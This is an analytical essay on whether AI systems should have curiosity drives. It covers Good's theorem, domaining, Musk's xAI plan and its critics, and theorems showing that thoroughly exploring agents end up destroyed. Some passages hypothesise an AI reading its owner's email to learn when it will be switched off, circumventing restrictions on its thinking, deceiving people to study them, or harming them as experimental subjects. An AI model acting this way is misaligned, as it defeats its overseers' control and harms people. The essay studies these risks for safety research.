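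The theorem doesn't show how an agent could estimate the value of something it knows almost nothing about. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss the example of an oddly coloured patch of dirt. A curious person might dig there for no particular reason and find buried treasure, though it seems no calculation could have justified digging.

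They reply that people are more curious about some things than others. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and they don't wonder at all why their hand is still attached to their wrist. These instincts reflect what was worth investigating in the past. A mind without them could study the same record and learn that information sometimes proves useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy of always checking on squawks, and of digging up odd patches when digging takes little effort. If one patch in a thousand hides something worth 500, digging is worth 0.5 on average, even if the agent has no idea what it might find.

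Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at leading people to useful knowledge. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, and students today often find the physics of lightning dull, though it is far more useful. An agent that estimated the value of information could redirect its attention much faster than evolution can adjust an emotion.

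They argue that such an agent wouldn't want to give itself the emotion, and compare doing so to taking a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You open car doors to go places, and the drug wouldn't help you buy groceries. It might even leave you opening and closing the door all day. They also imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that it would be happy with new desires and would never want to go back, but it declines them because it also predicts that there would then be fewer cubes.

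This reasoning makes another of their claims look doubtful, that an AI which starts with a curiosity drive might well replace it with the more efficient calculation. If the AI values discovery for its own sake, then it should refuse, by the same logic as with the titanium cubes, because the replacement would lead to less discovery. Their claim does work for a drive that the AI doesn't endorse, such as a habit that gets in the way of its other goals, and they do distinguish a drive from the mental machinery that approves of it. Still, a designer who doesn't want an AI to have a curiosity drive shouldn't expect the drive to disappear as the AI becomes more intelligent.

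They also accept that some AIs may not be purely calculating. Language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal goals, as humans did, and an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth knowing. They think these instincts would be very unlikely to resemble human curiosity.

### Novelty and boredom

People make a similar argument about novelty, saying that an agent that never got bored would keep repeating the same behaviour. The trade-off between exploration and exploitation already gives an agent a reason to try new things, but only while trying them might help it make better choices later.

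Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, never eating the same cake twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would switch to the best recipe and eat that cake until the end of time.

A small calculation shows why the eater stops experimenting. Suppose a new recipe is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, and the best so far scores 0.9. A new recipe scores 0.5 on average, so trying one lowers the expected score of that cake by 0.4. It has a one-in-ten chance of beating the old recipe, by 0.05 on average, which adds 0.005 to the expected score of every later cake. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if more than 80 cakes are still to come. If the best recipe scores 0.99, the number rises to 9,800.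 An eater with a novelty-seeking bonus of 0.5 for each new recipe would keep experimenting until the last cake.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, had made the same point about a paperclip maximiser. It would put a lot of thought into finding better methods at first, then less and less as the returns fell, while using its best method over and over. Aliens without human boredom might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found, forever. He concludes that humans want a steady supply of new things to learn as a terminal goal, although this desire began only as a means of exploring.

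Some readers doubted that it is even universal among humans. One pointed out that many people happily play the same racing game thousands of times. Another described boredom as a signal that the present activity isn't serving one's other goals. If boredom is therefore a way of dividing time among goals, an AI could use a schedule instead.

*In Praise of Boredom* defends novelty-seeking, ranking boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. Yudkowsky would be horrified by an AI that decided what the future contained and didn't care about variety. One can still want a limited AI to lack the drive, since a machine that does one job and stops leaves people to decide how interesting their lives should be.

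### Whether a beginner can do without curiosity

The arguments so far concern a mind that is already intelligent. One commenter on Soares's post accepted that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but asked how it would become a superintelligence in the first place. This seems to be the best remaining argument for a curiosity drive.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, has developed it furthest. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that sends it rewards. He expects that an AGI built on similar lines will need a curiosity reward to work. An experienced AI trying to invent a better solar cell could seek out surprises because it has learned that this tends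 to help, but an AI at the start of training hasn't learned this yet, so it has no sensible probabilities to put into the formula for $V$.

Even then, curiosity wouldn't be enough. Byrnes points out that an AGI with an undirected curiosity drive might be satisfied with studying the shapes of clouds, or with running Rule 110 in its head forever. Rule 110 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, and it produces endlessly complicated patterns. So he thinks an AGI may also need an innate interest in people, language or technology, as human babies have in faces and voices.

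*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* predicts that programmers will write the curiosity term by hand. Their source code will have a slot for the reward function, where they can put whatever they want. They already include curiosity in the reward function for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, because it works.

Yet Byrnes thinks this is bad for alignment. In an online discussion, he imagined an AI that finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about what people do when they are on fire, and it can't decide whether to save him. The AI is weighing the bonus $b$, which lost the farm a twentieth of a harvest, against his life. Byrnes would rather have an AI that seeks information because it wants to do something and expects the information to help, which is why he would read a mind-numbingly boring book.

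He therefore suggests that designers might switch the drive off once the AI knows enough to investigate for good reasons. Another participant objected that situations change, and that an incurious AI might fail to notice a fire hose. Byrnes answered that a chess program doesn't need an innate drive to protect its queen, because it can learn when losing the queen is bad, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. This answer is convincing for an AI capable of noticing that it is missing things and correcting for that. But switching off a reward doesn't automatically remove the habits it has already trained.

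A long reply to Soares's post disputes that beginners need curiosity at all. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. A robot cat could start with the trained network of earlier robot cats and adapt to its own body in seconds or minutes. Curiosity is useful to an animal that must learn for itself and will live long enough to use what it learns. Large fleets of agents that pool their experience can instead learn from simulations, from recordings of people doing foolish things, or from agents that mostly do what has worked best so far and occasionally act at random.

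A group of agents can explore even if none of them is curious. In *posterior sampling*, the designer gives each agent one hypothesis about the world, drawn at random according to its probability, and the agent acts as though that hypothesis were certainly true. Some agents succeed and others fail badly, and both outcomes help update a shared model. This can require some agents to wreck themselves so that the rest can learn, which is tolerable in a simulation but much less so on a public road.

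The same commenter cites GPT-4, a language model that became very capable without a built-in curiosity drive. This counts against a general rule that capable AI needs a curiosity reward. It isn't strong evidence against Byrnes, because his claim is about agents that learn as brains do. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. People had already done the exploring that the text records, and a model that imitates them could also pick up some of their curiosity.

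Whether an agent needs a curiosity reward probably depends on how designers train it. The argument for one is good when the agent starts from nothing and rewards are rare, but weak when the agent can start from other agents' experience. Even where the argument is good, it doesn't show that the agent must still value knowledge for its own sake after training.

### Domaining

Removing the drive removes only $b$. A soil test is still worth 0.2 of a harvest to the incurious AI on the farm, and the AI will also value any other information relevant to the harvest. If the owner might sell the field before the wheat is ripe, the AI has a reason to read the owner's email, and if the owner might switch it off, it has a reason to find out when. Such information becomes more valuable as more depends on it. With a thousand identical fields on the same soil, a single test is worth 200 harvests.

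Yudkowsky's principle of domaining is meant to limit this instrumental information-seeking too. The full entry in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* describes it as a kind of whitelist, so designers specify what the AI may think about instead of listing what it may not. For example, an AI shouldn't reason about its operators while working out how to build a molecular tool. Yudkowsky thinks many of the dangers come from reasoning that crosses subjects. A plan to deceive the operators requires knowledge of both them and the task, so an AI that never combines the two can't easily form one.

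Good's theorem shows that, by a maximiser's own standards, free information is never worse than none and is often better. Domaining is therefore difficult to impose on a maximiser, because it requires the agent to refuse some information that would help it. If the restriction is only imposed from outside on an agent that still maximises, the agent has a reason to look for a way around it.

It is also unclear how to draw the barrier, since most facts are linked to many others. The encyclopedia entry *Epistemic exclusion* considers an AI that is supposed to predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. If the AI gets better scores for predicting your electricity bill, it may develop an internal quantity that rises whenever the freezer in the basement is running. That quantity would represent part of what is in the basement, even though nobody has labelled it "basement". The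 entry's other example is a good mathematician that doesn't know or care whether 333 is prime. The answer follows from the rule that a number is divisible by 3 when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so the designer would have to remove that rule as well, and then whatever implies it.

Restricting what an AI thinks about may work only at first. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a scenario in which designers bar an AI from a kind of reasoning through which others could exploit it, instead of giving it defences against exploitation. The AI later finds that it can't do its job without lifting the bar. The designers' work on the bar is then wasted, and the AI has to build its own defences without their guidance. The post offers only this one scenario, but the difficulty seems general, because designers must decide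 what a task requires before anyone has done it, and they will sometimes be wrong. For example, an AI that can reason only about soil and weather could not discover that a wheat crop failed because a supplier mislabelled the seed.

Domaining also conflicts with another of Yudkowsky's principles, that the AI should have few side effects. An AI that knows only about wheat can't tell whether its fertiliser will poison a river. Yudkowsky proposes giving such questions to a separate component that can reason more freely but answers only yes or no. The planner can't use these answers in its search. This keeps the wider knowledge away from the planner, but some part of the system still has to have it.

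*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes a different approach, which is to penalise the agent for thinking, for instance by subtracting some utility whenever a bit changes inside it. The agent then has its own reason not to investigate when the penalty exceeds the value of the information. A penalty of 0.3 would stop the AI from testing the soil of one field, but it wouldn't stop the AI with a thousand fields, so the designer also has to limit how much is at stake. The penalty also depends on how much computation a conclusion takes, not on its subject, so an AI could still reach a dangerous conclusion about its operators if that took little computation.

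## Whether a curious superintelligence would preserve humanity

Domaining and penalties on thinking keep an AI from learning more than its job requires, but Elon Musk wants an AI that tries to understand everything. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes a talk Musk gave in July 2023 about his new company, xAI. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He guessed that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are less interesting than people.

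### Musk's argument

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The AI is maximally curious, so it wants above all to understand the universe.
2. A universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without.
3. A curious agent preserves what interests it.
4. Therefore, the AI preserves humanity.

Musk intends to train the AI to be curious, so whether curiosity would arise by itself doesn't matter here. But a curious AI could preserve humanity without bringing about the future he hopes for, in which there is no shortage of goods or services.

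Elon Musk gave two reasons for preferring curiosity to programmed morality, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The first is that a programmer would have to decide whose morality to use. The second is the "Waluigi" problem, named after the opposite of Luigi in the Super Mario games. An AI that has learned what good behaviour is has also learned what its opposite is, and a small disturbance might flip it from one to the other. Alexander replies that OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard against praising Hitler, and he never saw it flip. He adds that even if such flips are common, a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

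Musk has since restated the view several times. *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (Newsio, 2025) reports that he named truth, beauty and curiosity. In a January 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that truth keeps the AI sane, curiosity leads it to foster sentient life, and a sense of beauty makes the future great. In July, according to a transcript on Cockatoo, he again called truth-seeking and curiosity the most important things for AI safety.

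He gave a longer version of the argument in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Elon Musk*. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious and exists, so it will want intelligence to last, grow and take more forms. He said it will also want to see where humanity goes. He granted that these are only probabilities and that Grok might not stick to its mission.

### Interesting by which measure

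The second premise requires people to be interesting to the AI, and that depends on what its curiosity measures. Suppose it measures surprisal, the reward that keeps a robot in front of a noisy television. A person who types ten characters a second, each equally likely to be a space or any of 26 letters, produces about 48 bits of surprisal a second. Eight billion such typists produce about 380 billion. A screen with a million pixels that turn black or white at random sixty times a second produces 60 million, so about 6,300 screens would match all the typists. People do more than type, but the AI could build more screens. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a flaw like this, where something people would find very boring scores higher than people do.

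An agent that wants information gain or learning progress isn't fooled by noise, and it would probably find people worth studying for a while, since their behaviour is complicated without being random. But it might not care about the same things in people that they care about themselves. Alexander imagines that fingerprints turn out to be the most complex thing about humans, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and leave people with only nutrient sludge to eat.

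A designer could instead tell the AI to be curious about whatever people find interesting. The designer would then have to decide whose interests count, because people find different things interesting. Musk hoped to avoid a similar question.

The AI could also choose something other than people or rocks. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Musk in February, asked why it wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would only yield slightly more robots, all identical, and would lose the information about how humanity might develop. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot. It could also make Alexander's sentient lizard-people, which it might start to find more interesting than humans after studying humans for a thousand years.

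Musk has a good point that an AI would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone if it could collect the rest of the sun's energy, since he estimates that only about half a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. That might be enough to save people from an AI that is easily satisfied. But a maximiser would still try to learn as much as possible with the last half-billionth, so it would replace humans if it could learn slightly more from lizard-people or a large computer.

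### What happens to the things a curious agent studies

The third premise is the weakest, because an agent can be very interested in something and still destroy it. Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Shin recalls a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps the last five people alive to torture them.

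Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. People have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, which curiosity explains better than it explains the protected zones.

Even a curious AI with no taste for cruelty might not need living people. In a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares argues that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Alexander suggests that the AI could instead dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity, who have only preferences about traffic. He predicts that the AI would scan everyone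 and vaporise the originals.

The strength of this objection depends on what the AI wants to know. If it wants to learn the general principles of intelligent life, simulations would probably serve it better than people, because it could rerun them under any conditions it liked. If it wants to know what this particular civilisation will do next, a crude simulation would soon diverge from reality, and the most reliable method may be to leave people alone and watch them. Musk seems to mean this second kind of curiosity when he talks about seeing how humanity develops. But an AI could want to understand the universe without caring much about what humanity does next.

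Caution is also a reason for an AI to delay destroying humanity, even if it cares only about knowledge. Once humanity is gone, the AI can't study people to answer any questions it thinks of later. This reason becomes weaker as the AI's records improve, since a detailed enough scan could answer most of those questions.

### Whether the interest would last

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding machines for learning progress, made a prediction similar to Musk's some years earlier. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he expects intelligent machines to be "super interested" in people and in their own origins until they understand life and civilisation, and then to be more interested in one another. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he again predicts that AI scientists will want to know how they emerged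 from civilisation. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that they will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anybody does.

His theory implies this, because a reward for learning progress stops when there is nothing left to learn. Alexander gives the example of scientists who sometimes made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

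Musk could reply that the AI would never finish learning about people because they keep doing new things. That is possible, but the AI would have to find those things hard to predict, and a superintelligence might learn much faster than human societies change.

Schmidhuber isn't worried about what happens after the machines lose interest in people, because he thinks they will leave for space, which has about a billion times more sunlight than the Earth. He argues that beings mostly fight when they want the same things, and that there are still lots of frogs even though people are much smarter than frogs. But he concedes that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they didn't know existed. Such accidents seem more likely on the scale he describes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), where self-replicating robot factories transform the solar system. Machines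 that had lost interest in people would need some other reason to keep sunlight reaching the Earth.

### Whether anyone could build it

Alexander also argues that xAI won't get the curious AI it wants, whereas the objections so far have assumed it will. Training rewards behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. If the trainers reward whatever looks curious, an AI that goes on to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the atoms that people find interesting. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about what was left.

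The trouble in this example comes from the difference between wanting to find things out and wanting to be certain. An agent that wants to find out what is in a locked box gains nothing by burning it, but an agent that wants to be certain of the box's current contents can burn it and be certain that it contains ash. The two agents would behave alike as long as opening boxes was the easiest way to become certain.

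Alexander says this problem is no worse for Musk than for anyone else, since nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. But he thinks some features of Musk's plan make the problem harder to solve than it would be with an AI that follows orders. Companies can sell an obedient AI and find its faults in ordinary office work before it becomes dangerous. They can also ask it to help with alignment research, which a curious AI might abandon to study insects. And if someone orders an obedient AI to be curious and it starts vivisecting people, they can order it to stop.

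Musk doesn't believe people will have that last option. He told Patel that it would be foolish to expect to control machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things, so the best anyone can do is give them good values. This is probably the main disagreement between him and Alexander. If Musk is right about control, obedience isn't a safe alternative, but his own plan also becomes riskier, because nobody could correct an AI that had learned the wrong kind of curiosity.

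Patel also asked how xAI would keep Grok truth-seeking and stop it from cheating on its training tasks. Musk talked about testing Grok's designs against the laws of physics, and about tools for tracing a mistake to its cause in the network or the training. These approaches might well make Grok more accurate, but they aren't methods for making it curious.

### Telling the truth and wanting to know everything

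Musk usually mentions truth-seeking and curiosity together, but an AI could have either without the other. An AI that seeks truth in its answers checks what it says and doesn't assert things it disbelieves, and it could do this without ever starting an inquiry of its own. An AI that wanted to know everything might lie to people all the time to learn how they behave. Psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects because some experiments don't work if the subjects know what the experimenter is testing.

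Musk's main argument for truthfulness is that an AI might "go insane" if its makers force it to believe contradictory things. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. If the argument is good, it applies equally to an AI that does one limited job and then stops, so it isn't a reason to make an AI curious.

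Seeking the truth about nature also doesn't make an agent care about people. Patel pointed out that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany made real discoveries, and nobody would want those regimes' scientists to become more powerful as a result. Musk replied that a scientist who can't escape a system will work within it, whether or not he believes in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it supports Patel's point, because the regimes could use their discoveries either way. Patel added that an AI could be right about physics and still mislead people about what it had done.

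### Better versions of the argument

Musk's defenders could say that a curious AI would watch people from a distance, as a field biologist watches gorillas, because interfering would spoil the observations. This is true for some questions, but others involve causes that only an experiment would reveal, and an AI with no other values would have no reason to avoid experimenting on them. It would also eventually lose interest in people.

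When Musk talks about different types of consciousness, he may be imagining an AI that wants many kinds of minds to exist, whether or not it can still learn from them. Such an AI would have a reason to preserve people even after it had understood them completely, because they would still be a distinct kind of mind. But this motive is no longer curiosity, and a few thousand people in a reserve might be enough to satisfy it. Miserable societies would also add variety, just as happy ones would.

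In December 2026, Musk gave a reason for an AI to preserve humans that doesn't depend on their being interesting. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports his suggestion that digital minds may turn out to be fragile, and that humans, who are resilient in the Earth's environment, could serve as a safeguard. This reason would apply to any AI that wanted intelligence to survive, even an incurious one. It would no longer apply once the AI had a more reliable backup, and it wouldn't require the AI to keep humans free or happy.

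The most promising version makes curiosity one value among several. Alexander accepts that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the entire plan for making the AI safe. An AI that also cared enough about people wouldn't dissect them, replace them with simulations, or abandon them when it got bored. But training in the right goal would still be difficult, and that difficulty would now apply to each value.

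But in this version, the AI's concern for people is what protects them. Valuing truth and beauty doesn't obviously include that concern, since a lifeless nebula can be beautiful. In the January interview, the host mentioned two more direct proposals, respect for all sentient life and Geoffrey Hinton's idea of giving AIs maternal instincts. If developers could reliably make an AI curious, they could presumably use similar methods to make it care about people, and then its treatment of them wouldn't depend on how interesting it found them.

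Musk originally objected that someone would have to choose whose morality to use. This objection is weak against a value as widely shared as not exterminating humanity, and he no longer seems to hold it consistently. According to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he said in the December interview that he wanted to give AI the American values of freedom of action and freedom of thought, while acknowledging that much of the world doesn't share them.

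## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

An AI that experimented on people out of curiosity would harm them, but an AI can also do permanent damage while exploring for an ordinary reason, such as finding a faster way to deliver parcels, because it hasn't yet learned which actions are dangerous. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, which means an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. In an ergodic world, a parcel robot that takes a wrong turn can always drive back, so it can try every street and lose only time.

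Researchers make this assumption because they can prove very little without it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which before it chooses and can't go back afterwards, so no learning method can guarantee a high reward. Other researchers avoid the problem by letting engineers return the agent to its starting point after each attempt.

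Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an algorithm designed for a world without permanent mistakes can fail completely in a world that has them. On real streets, for example, a train could destroy a robot at a level crossing, and nobody could reset it. By contrast, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often works nearly as well with another.

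### Learning to be optimal anywhere

Cohen, Catt and Hutter asked what happens to an agent that explores very thoroughly when the environment isn't ergodic. By step $t$ the agent has a history $h_{<t}$ of actions, observations and rewards, with each reward between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the expected total reward from then on if the agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled so that getting the highest possible reward at every step gives a value of 1. $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy for an agent that already knows the environment.

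An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities, which excludes very little. An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average shortfall has to vanish:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

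Suppose one gambling machine pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the worse machine must fall to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep deliberately returning to the worse machine, as long as the share of its time spent there shrinks toward zero.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, so a robot at the bottom of a well counts as optimal if it can't earn more from there. Plaut and colleagues object to calling this success. But the leniency makes Cohen and colleagues' result more striking, because they show that even a guarantee this weak is ruinous.

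Three known agents have one of these guarantees. All of them are Bayesian, so they assign a probability to each possible environment and update it as they learn:

- The *Thompson sampling* agent applies posterior sampling to a single agent, which draws a new environment to act on from time to time. It is weakly optimal.
- *BayesExp* explores in bursts whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold, which falls over time. It is also weakly optimal.
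- *Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to take a step of one if it expects to learn more from it. It is strongly optimal, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the first agent shown to be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Earlier work had shown that an agent with a deterministic policy can't achieve this. An agent that acts partly at random can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring at each step shrinks to zero, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

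### Why thorough exploration ends in disaster

Under the 2020 theorem's one assumption about the environment, if an agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 any given event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

An event stays accessible if some situation that a program could recognise keeps recurring, and a fixed course of action available there, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction is no longer accessible. The term would be odd for a chess program, but a robot in the real world would have to be very confined before it had no way to destroy itself. They mention that mental hospitals know a patient can do so with a pen.

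The assumption, called *No Heaven*, is that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. This means the agent never reaches a point from which it can expect almost perfect reward indefinitely, though it may still receive a perfect reward now and then.

To see how the proof works, suppose the parcel robot keeps coming to a level crossing with its lights flashing. Each time it drives across, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed. The robot has driven across 40 times and gained nothing. Now imagine a second environment, identical to the real one except that every reward after the 41st crossing is 1.

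1. A program could compute this second environment, so the robot's guarantee covers it too.
2. Until the 41st crossing, the robot sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves in the same way.
3. Suppose it never crosses again. In the second environment it would keep arriving at the crossing, where it could get a value of 1, and keep settling for less. Because of No Heaven, the shortfall wouldn't shrink to zero.
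4. This contradicts the guarantee, so the robot must cross a 41st time.

The same argument then applies to the 42nd crossing and every later one. The general result is the "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable course of action from it, for any number of steps, infinitely often.

The rest is arithmetic. If each of $N$ separate attempts has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all is at most

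$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the robot has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 crossings and less than a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. The chance approaches zero as the attempts continue because the risk never drops below a fixed minimum. If each crossing were half as dangerous as the last, the robot might survive an endless series of them.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either destruction happens or it stops being regularly accessible, in which case opportunities for it may continue but become rarer and rarer. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even when the No Heaven assumption is false.

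The robot has to make the 41st crossing, even if it doesn't think the crossing is likely to lead to paradise, because its designers wanted a guarantee for every computable environment, however improbable. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, he sensibly never jumped, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

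### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can instead explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward.

The agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step onwards, or else never pays at all. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2, and gives each possible starting step $i$ a probability of

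$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

so the probability that the action pays from the very beginning ($i=0$) is 1/4. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

If the agent always takes the safe action, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the other action once, at the start. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 and can continue getting 1 forever. Otherwise it gets 0 and goes back to the safe action, which leaves it with $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Its expected value is

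$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

so it should explore. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if another try were certain to reveal the paying action whenever there is one, the expected value would be only

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

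which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good. There is a chance of about 1 in 103 that the action will start to pay later and the agent will miss it. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but by its own estimates it is making the right choice.

If the first try in the same calculation also had a probability $p$ of ending all reward, its expected value would be $0.5875(1-p)$, and the agent would try it only if $p$ were below about 0.15. A curiosity bonus worth 0.1, paid whether or not the agent survived, would raise that limit to about 0.32. So a curiosity drive can make an otherwise cautious agent accept roughly twice the risk of destroying itself.

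### What the theorem leaves open

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the problem of safe exploration is fundamental and won't go away as AI improves. This is true for designers who insist on asymptotic optimality, but they can avoid the result by accepting a weaker guarantee. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the disaster takes to happen, so it could be billions of years away. And the theorem relies on a guarantee that covers environments as contrived as the one with the magical 41st crossing. If a designer could rule out such environments in advance, the robot wouldn't need to keep testing for them.

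The theorem concerns how much an agent explores, whatever the reason, so it doesn't show that a curiosity drive is deadly. Thompson sampling, for example, explores without rewarding information. Even Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it can't escape. Inq borrows that agent's way of exploring but plans expeditions of limited length, so a short expedition can end in a trap if it reveals enough information on the way.

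The theorem applies to more than the agent's own destruction. $E$ can be any event that would appear in a complete record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, such as the robot killing a pedestrian. Under the same assumptions, a strongly optimal robot would eventually kill a pedestrian or lose the ability to do so. Giving it zero reward for each death wouldn't help, because it would still have to allow for an environment in which the next death brings perfect reward forever. A pedestrian's death wouldn't end the robot's experiments, so the robot would continue them for as long as the opportunity recurred, though in practice people would presumably switch it off.

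Few designers of real robots would demand such a guarantee, but small risks still add up when they are repeated. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone, a robot that tries it 100 times has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing at least one injury. Ten thousand robots that each try it once will injure ten people on average.

Harm to people is in one way a harder problem than harm to the agent. An agent that maximises expected reward already has an instrumental reason to avoid its own destruction, but it has a reason to avoid injuring people only if injuries reduce its reward, directly or indirectly. It could therefore protect itself carefully while taking serious risks with people's safety.

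### Letting a mentor explore

Children face the same problem, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents solve it by making a child's surroundings almost ergodic. A child can break an arm while learning what is dangerous, but parents try to make sure she can't break her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know which unknown things are too risky to investigate.

Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that people trust. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. The probability that it defers is

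$$p_t = \sum_{m}\sum_{k<m} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\Big\{1, \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected $k$ steps ago to gain from following the mentor for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. The information can be about the environment or the mentor's behaviour. When Mentee expects to learn nothing more from the mentor, $p_t$ is zero.

With probability 1, Mentee's rate of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The rate falls to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever. By the time it has mostly stopped deferring, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its own policy if that policy earned less.

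The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The three self-directed agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

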